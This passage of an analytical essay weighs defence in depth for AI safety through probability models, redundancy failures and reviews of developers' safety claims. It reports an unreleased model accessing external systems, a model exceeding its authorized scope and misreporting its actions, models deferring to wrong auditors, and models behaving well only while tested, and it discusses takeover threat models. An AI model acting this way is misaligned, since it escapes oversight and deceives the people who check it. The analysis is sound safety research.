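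One of the risks they classify is an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such an agent would try to reach everyone and could anticipate survivors' plans, which makes resilience less reliable. If that pushes e close to 100%, the advice about asteroids applies again, and the money should go to the earlier layers.

### One strong argument or several weaker ones

In the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) starts from the suspicion that an idea that only gets praise must have downsides. OscarD agrees that returns diminish, since the thousandth nuclear warhead adds much less deterrence than the tenth. Spreading effort also makes use of people with different skills, and a layer that doesn't stop an attacker may still delay them or raise the alarm.

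Defences differ greatly in how much they achieve for the resources spent. OscarD suggests that faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been a better use of resources early in the Covid pandemic than the many layers of masks, distancing and contact tracing. A single researcher may also achieve more by staying with one layer, because the returns on a small effort can increase as it grows. Each added layer also makes the whole system harder to understand.

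The most important objection for AI is that adding weak layers doesn't stop a strong enough attacker, which resembles MIRI's complaint about a series of mediocre fences. No amount of consumer antivirus software will keep out a government's hackers. If six independent layers each miss 10% of ordinary attacks, together they miss one in a million. But an attacker who beats each layer 95% of the time will get through all six 74% of the time. A single layer that this attacker beats only 20% of the time would be far better. Chris Leong made the same point in a comment, comparing the layers to six children lined up in front of a tank.

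Another commenter, zeshen, had never seen safety engineers treat defence in depth as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. In their field, the lesson of the Swiss cheese model is that even a great barrier needs another behind it. OscarD answered that limited resources force the choice. zeshen is right about the purpose of the principle, but the principle doesn't determine how to divide limited resources. A third commenter, niplav, wondered whether the Swiss cheese model is misleading because real plans have far more dimensions than a drawing. niplav guessed that blocking every path would then take many more layers, but withdrew the guess.

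OscarD would "far prefer" one very strong and fairly simple argument that a superintelligence is aligned, with steps people can easily check, to many independent but fuzzier ones. OscarD concedes that strong, simple arguments are hard to find and may contain an unforeseen mistake.

Suppose the strong argument puts the risk at one in a million but has a 1% chance of containing a fatal mistake. The 1% then matters far more than the one in a million. Three looser arguments, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, would do slightly better if their errors were independent, since all three would be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But if there is also a 2% chance that all three rest on the same false assumption, such as that the AI isn't deceiving its testers, that rises to about 2.8%, and the single argument is more reliable. Reviewers can also reduce the 1% by checking each step of the strong argument,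 while it is much less clear how to do that with a looser one. Adding a second argument to the strong one would still help, provided they didn't share assumptions.

OscarD also worries that researchers might find aligning a superintelligence so daunting that they never seriously attempt it and build lots of smaller layers instead.

### When an extra layer does harm

In all these examples, an unhelpful layer only wastes money, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that it can also make things worse. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) in response to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he gives three reasons for caution. An extra component can cause a failure that disables all the others. People may work less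 carefully if they think others will catch their mistakes. And people who feel safer may take bigger risks.

Aircraft engines illustrate the first. Downer imagines a plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. With one engine, the plane is lost 10% of the time. A second engine cuts that to 2.8%, but a third raises it to 3.0% and a fourth to 3.9%, because each added engine can also explode. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far more reliable engines, to argue that its 777 was safer with two.

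Yellman (2006) replied that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls, and distinguished failures that one unit causes in others from failures with a common external cause. Adding engines to a plane doesn't change the risk that volcanic ash will stop them all, but it does raise the risk that one will explode and damage the others. Similarly, an AI monitor with permission to change files or shut down servers could damage the other layers if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over, whereas a filter that can only block requests could not.

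Guards can be dangerous in the same way, since any of them might be working for the other side. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site that keeps hiring guards until its managers feel secure. Security rose at first, then fell as the force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it and more infiltrators got in. The simulation isn't based on data from real sites, but its recommendation to expand supervision along with the force is sensible.

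Extra layers also need something to coordinate them. When an engine fails, a person or a device has to notice, work out which engine it is and shut it down. Downer points out that this coordinator can't simply have a backup, because then something would have to coordinate the coordinators. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, one of a Boeing 737's two engines failed and the pilots shut down the other. A safety device can also physically obstruct the system it protects. Farnam Street recounts that one at the Fermi nuclear reactor broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

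Sagan's example of false confidence is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals (O-rings), one as a backup for the other. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might stop the main seal from working. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster wanted to postpone, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold made both seals less resilient, and both failed. Other writers on the disaster put more weight on pressure to launch or, like the sociologist Diane Vaughan, on an engineering culture that had come to accept growing risks as normal.

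Taking more risks because of a new safeguard isn't always a mistake. If a safeguard cuts the risk of each launch to a tenth and NASA responds by launching ten times as often, NASA flies more missions at the same yearly risk. The harm comes from overestimating the safeguard. If NASA launches ten times as often but the safeguard only halves the risk of each launch, because whatever makes the first seal fail tends to make the second fail too, the yearly risk is five times as high. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, too, overcompensation alone didn't make security worse.

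### When checkers rely on each other

More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that the reviewers missed the error partly because there were so many of them.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, turned the suspicion into a model. Each of n people independently checks a system for an error. If they all miss it, the system crashes and each of them pays a penalty. Being careful lowers a person's own miss rate, m, but costs effort. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally careful, each person stops when

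(chance of an error) × m^(n − 1) × penalty = cost of lowering m a little further

The term m^(n − 1) is the chance that all the others miss the error. It shrinks as the team grows, so each person has less reason to be careful, and m rises.

Whether the whole team gets worse depends on how quickly the effort needed for extra care rises. We can measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which the effort needed for the next small improvement rises when m falls by 1%. Cheng proves that adding people makes a crash less likely only if this elasticity is above 1. When it is high, relaxing a little saves a lot of effort, so people don't relax much. The table shows how often the whole team misses an error if one person alone would miss 10% of errors.

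| Elasticity | One checker | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody relaxes | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 22% | 25% |

The row for an elasticity of 1 matches Varian's result that the number of identical agents makes no difference under total effort. The last row is less alarming than it looks, because Cheng considers only the outcome in which everyone is equally careful. With two checkers there is another equilibrium, in which one checks as carefully as they would alone and the other does nothing, so adding the second checker neither helps nor does harm. A manager can avoid both outcomes by planting known errors and holding each person responsible for the ones they miss.

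Ghaffarzadegan also found that shirking alone wastes effort but doesn't reduce security in the end, provided the site hires enough guards. In the simulation, when there are 20% more guards than normal, each works at 70% effectiveness, so together they provide only 84% of the original protection. It takes about 17 shirking guards to do the work of ten attentive ones, so an administrator who went from ten guards to 12 and stopped there would have made the site less safe.

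*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that people are more likely to slack off when they check after a partner who performs well, and that a poor partner can even make them try harder. This is a problem for human oversight of AI, because a reviewer may pay less attention as the AI monitor that checks before them improves.

AI reviewers can also defer too much. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave models problems to solve and told them that other AI auditors had agreed on an answer, which was wrong. With two such auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on software problems fell from 100% to 23%. In one set-up the reasoning was valid 68% of the time but only 23% of the final answers were right, so the models often worked out the right answer and then gave the auditors' answer instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never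 did this. The auditors were imaginary, so mentioning another reviewer in a prompt may be enough to make the model that reads it a less reliable reviewer.

Companies can rely on each other too, and a badly placed rule can encourage them to. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer who builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts it for one use. Both can add safety, and they share the revenue, which in the simplest version grows with the product's final safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, split equally, and each company pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1.0. If a regulator then makes the specialist alone responsible for bringing the product up to 0.8, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add the full 0.8. The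 developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8. If the regulator also requires the developer to add 0.5, safety returns to 1.0.

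## Judging published AI safety arguments

People who publish arguments about AI safety rarely draw a fault tree, so readers usually have to work out the structure for themselves. Five questions cover most of what the tree would show:

1. What counts as failure?
2. Which components must all hold, and which back each other up?
3. Is anything searching for gaps?
4. What evidence is there that the layers fail separately?
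5. What happens after one layer fails?

The last question matters because a broken layer does the most damage while nobody knows about it. Suppose two independent layers each work for ten years on average before they break. If a repair takes a week, each layer is down about 0.2% of the time, and both are down together about 0.0004% of the time. If nobody notices a break for a year, those figures rise to 9% and 0.8%. The system then spends over 2,000 times as long with neither layer working, even though the layers break no sooner.

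### Which harms a developer's layers cover

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement of principles, divides failures into misuse by people, misaligned AI and disruption of society. OpenAI says it layers its defences so that an incident could occur only if all of them failed. It trains models to respect safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and withstand hostile inputs. Its defences outside the model are monitoring after release, open-source intelligence (information gathered from public sources) and information security.

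Whether all of these really would have to fail depends on the route to harm. Here is a rough reading for three routes.

| Layer | A customer wants help with a weapon | A thief copies the model | A misaligned model acts inside the company before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Can stop it | Can stop it until the thief retrains the model | Has already failed |
| Monitoring after release | Can stop it | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
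| Open-source intelligence | May give a warning | May give a warning | Unlikely to help |
| Information security | Doesn't apply | Can stop it | Can limit what the model reaches |

The list includes two real layers of defence against the customer but only one against the misaligned model, and nothing on it addresses disruption of society. The four training goals count as one layer because they all shape the same model, and a model that only pretended to be aligned could defeat them together. OpenAI tests its components individually and end to end, which is the right way to find a joint miss rate, but the statement doesn't include that rate.

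After a failure, OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing each system and learning from its faults how to make the next one safe. This works if AI improves gradually. OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump to AGI, and that if one were coming, developers could only practise by treating present systems with outsized caution, as it did when it held back GPT-2. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagrees with several of them. A reader who expects a sudden jump should give much less weight to repairs after a failure when judging OpenAI's layered defences.

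Some of OpenAI's later claims are narrower. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though new models could pose a "high" risk and would reduce that risk with a "layered safety stack". Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, lists only measures concerning cyber defence and harmful requests, so the claim is about misuse and gives no reason to expect protection from a misaligned model. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but complying with a law isn't evidence about how often layers fail together either.

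Misbehaviour by models themselves became harder to ignore in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. The company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In a post about models that work on long tasks, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth. It now monitors where a whole sequence of actions is heading, because individually permitted steps can add up to a prohibited outcome.

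OpenAI also turned failures it had observed into tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. So people noticed the failures, stopped and made repairs, which is a good answer to the fifth question. It does less to answer the fourth, because if a company bases both its training and its testing on the same list of incidents, both may miss a kind of failure that isn't on the list.

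Google DeepMind's 2025 plan treats misuse and misalignment separately, which makes its layers of defence easier to count. Its second line of defence against misalignment is designed to be a separate layer, but only measurement can show whether it would work against a very capable model.

Official reports recommend independent layers of defence but don't show that anyone has achieved this independence. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, others still work. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds controls outside the model, such as those on training data, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still favours layering. Because this advice covers general-purpose AI as a whole, readers can't learn from it how many layers protect against any one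 harm.

The 2025 edition suggests a way to find out. Developers could write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system's risks stay below a limit. Since a safety case may leave out important risks, reviewers could also read a "risk case" by outside experts who have looked for ways the system could cause harm.

### A late catch at OpenAI

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Geo News (2026), in a report on the cancelled launch, attributes the decision to internal tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope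 and one of whether it accurately reported its actions.

A later check caught a flaw that training had left in the model, so the two layers don't always fail together. The case rules out very little else, because catching the one known flaw is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a check that misses 95% of such flaws. Flaws that both layers miss are also missing from the record, because a model with one looks just like a safe model at release.

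These evaluations found faults that the model displayed while OpenAI was testing it. A model that recognized the tests and behaved well until they ended could have passed both. Models whose training has gone most badly wrong are the most likely to do this, so the evaluations may be least able to detect the most serious flaws.

The case is better evidence about the people involved. Somebody read the results, and OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a model meant for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. But cancelling a release protects only against risks from public use, and the model that accessed external systems during the cyber test was also unreleased. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI says it has since extended that monitoring.

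Repairing the model could also select for flaws that the same two evaluations can't detect, unless OpenAI keeps some tests out of the process.

### Whether one failure can be final

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that even a brilliant safety idea would be useless without infrastructure to apply it. Finding flaws in software does little good without a way to send out signed updates. A safety idea also needs a chain of people to adopt it, which can be slow. Researchers knew about weaknesses in MD5, a method of producing digital fingerprints of files, in 1996. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

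Barak also considers detection more important than refusal. An attacker needs to get past a model's refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every query. If a plot takes 20 queries, and each has an independent 10% chance of being detected, only 12% of such plots stay hidden. This calculation suits misuse by customers, but not a misaligned AI that plans out of sight and needs to take only one harmful action.

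Barak wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and mitigation, to guard against misaligned AI. Barak also holds that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If so, alignment is one layer of defence among several, and its failure would not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Their core argument is that training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its developers want, that an AI with other goals would have reason to get rid of people, and that a superintelligence would be able to do it. Nobody would be left to correct the mistake, so alignment has to work the first time.

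The case for catastrophe is conjunctive, since all three steps have to be true. Someone who gave each step an independent 90% chance would put the chance of extinction at 73%, which is terrible but well short of the certainty in the title. The argument becomes a weakest-link argument about safeguards only if one accepts all three steps. The superintelligence would then be the kind of adversary Yudkowsky described in his earlier writing on security, and it would work against every layer at once.

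A common objection is that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. Developers could start with AI agents they trust to carry out year-long research projects, have them align slightly more capable successors, and repeat. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too smart and dangerous to trust. Supporters of the gradual approach answer that the first agents wouldn't have to outthink the best human researchers, because each generation needs to oversee only the next one.

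Aligning AI one generation at a time replaces one large step with a chain of small ones. If alignment survives each step with an independent probability of 98%, it survives ten steps 82% of the time and fifty steps 36% of the time. If checks between the steps catch and repair nine out of ten failures, each step succeeds 99.8% of the time, and all fifty succeed 90% of the time. Positive correlation between the steps would also make it more likely that all of them succeed, as in any chain. But a misaligned generation would also be checking its successor, so the repairs may stop when they are needed.

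The right value for the 98% depends partly on how similar the steps are. An agent that follows instructions on one research project will probably follow them on another much like it. But an AI that can reason about anything may start to ask why it is doing the work, and its experience overseeing a chatbot may not prepare it to oversee a system that designs drugs. Computer security is a discouraging precedent, since engineers keep patching holes while new features open others. The figure is hard to measure before anyone has taken the later steps.

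### A bottleneck in every safeguard

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures might make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps the climber get higher first, so it makes the fall more dangerous. Similarly, in their view, a safeguard that delays the first AI failure means that AI will be more powerful when the failure comes. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt ordinary measures such as sterilizing surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

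Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can be made good enough to prevent failure forever. They argue that every safeguard depends on a fallible bottleneck, such as the people who write the rules or the code, or the device that cuts the power, and they think there is a realistic limit to how reliable any of these can be. The same bottlenecks limit attempts to reduce the damage after a failure. Dung and Mai also start from the premise that safeguards are fallible, and conclude that developers should use several layers of them.

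These conclusions differ because every safeguard can have a bottleneck without all of them sharing the same one. If no bottleneck can be more than 99% reliable, three safeguards that share one will all fail together at least 1% of the time, while three with independent bottlenecks could all fail together as rarely as once in a million times. Regulators, programmers and power switches are different bottlenecks, so listing them shows a limit on each safeguard's reliability but not on the safeguards' combined reliability. That would require evidence that the bottlenecks fail together, for example because one AI could deceive both the regulators and the programmers.

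Cappelen and colleagues have two more reasons for pessimism. Near-perfect safety requires very precise control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without precision. Also, even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases danger, the balance will fluctuate, so danger will sometimes be ahead. Both are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but neither shows that delaying it is bad.

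That conclusion depends on looking only at the first failure. Suppose the damage from a failure starts at 1 and grows by 10% a year, and a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 20%. The expected damage from the first failure rises from 1.1 to 1.7, as the climbing example predicts. But the expected damage from all failures over ten years falls from 8.0 to 3.2. Cappelen and colleagues argue that looking at the whole series doesn't change the conclusion, because the reasoning about one climb applies to every climb. This holds for a fixed number of falls, but over a fixed number of years the safeguard also reduces the expected number of falls.

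If the first failure could kill everyone, there is no series of failures whose damage can be added up. However, the damage then has a maximum, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that in this case their argument applies only until a fall might be fatal. They also look more favourably on measures that both prevent a fall and soften it, such as handles on the rock that the climber can grab on the way down. Limits on what an AI agent can access may work like this, since they prevent some failures and reduce the damage from others.

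### Survival stories as layers

Two of the same philosophers later built an argument out of layers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
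- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful choice as destruction, and consider a period of a few thousand years. If f1 to f4 are the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

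P(doom) = f1 × f2 × f3 × f4

If four independent layers each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is about 66%. It falls to 6.25% if each layer has a 50% chance of working, and to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

Those results are right, but the preprint contains some minor errors. For four layers that each work between 5% and 25% of the time, it gives a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power. In the preprint, the optimist also rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of their estimates of doom. Their estimates of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

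Like Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula for extinction, this one doesn't assume independence, but the conditional figures are hard to supply. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that we live in an easy world, where each layer works 90% of the time, or a hard one, where each works 10% of the time. Each layer then has a 50% chance of failing, and treating four such layers as independent gives a risk of 6.25%. The correct answer is the average of 0.01% and 66%, or about 33%. Each failure makes the hard world more likely, so the four failure rates to multiply are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%.

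Cappelen and colleagues say at the start that the challenges to each story are structurally independent of those to the others. They later grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since an AI in conflict with humanity would also be harder to control. Anyone estimating the chance that oversight works should therefore assume the AI is already hostile.

A safeguard that works can also weaken another layer of defence, a ban on AI development, by preventing the accidents that would build support for it. One paper describes a scenario in which a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. The paper suggests that some safety work should aim to turn accidents and near misses into support for a ban, though it doesn't propose causing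 any. Publicising what safeguards catch can reduce the conflict between the two layers. For example, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, people outside the company received a warning even though the check had worked.

The long time span especially weakens oversight, a layer that is itself a long chain because it has to work every year. A system of oversight with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have a 95% chance of failing over 3,000 years. In this model, an AI that helps a terrorist group destroy humanity doesn't count as aligned, even though it may be aligned with its users. Someone who considers only rogue AI and not misuse will probably set the alignment figure too high.

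The list may also be missing some layers. Leonard Dung, co-author of the comparison of alignment techniques, argues that the method therefore gives only an upper bound on the risk, and suggests a fifth story in which aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones. If that had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, it would halve the risk. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle but doubt that they have left out much. They compare their list to the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party, which usually include the real one. This is only mildly reassuring, because we know far less about the next few thousand years than about why people miss parties. The result is also an upper bound only if the four figures are right, and someone who forgets to update them after each failure will underestimate the risk.

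The method still helps locate a disagreement. Cappelen and colleagues point out that to keep the risk at or below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must also give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working. A critic who thinks the risk is lower can say which of the two figures should be higher, and why.

### How the arguments compare

The table covers only the structure of each argument, so it doesn't show who is right about the overall risk. An argument with a sound structure can contain bad numbers, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

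| Argument | What counts as failure | Structure | What searches for gaps | Evidence that layers fail separately | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misuse or misalignment | A stack, with few layers on some routes | Attackers, and possibly the model | Tests, but no joint miss rate | Pause, repair, add tests |
| Google DeepMind's plan | Misuse and misalignment, separately | A stack for each | Attackers, and possibly the model | Separate by design | System-level measures limit the harm |
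| *International AI Safety Report* | Harm from general-purpose AI | A stack | Depends on the harm | Recommended, not shown | Other layers should still work |
| *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* | Large-scale harm from AI in use | A stack centred on detection | Mainly attackers | Comparison with computer security | Investigate and respond |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Human extinction | A chain, if its three steps are true | The superintelligence | None expected, since one adversary attacks every layer | No second try |
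| Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne | At least 10,000 deaths in one event | A bottleneck in each layer, not shown to be shared | Nothing needs to | Different bottlenecks, dependence unknown | Later failures are worse |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Destruction of humanity within a few thousand years | Four layers with conditional failure rates | A misaligned AI, once alignment fails | Alignment and oversight share challenges | The remaining layers may be less likely to hold |
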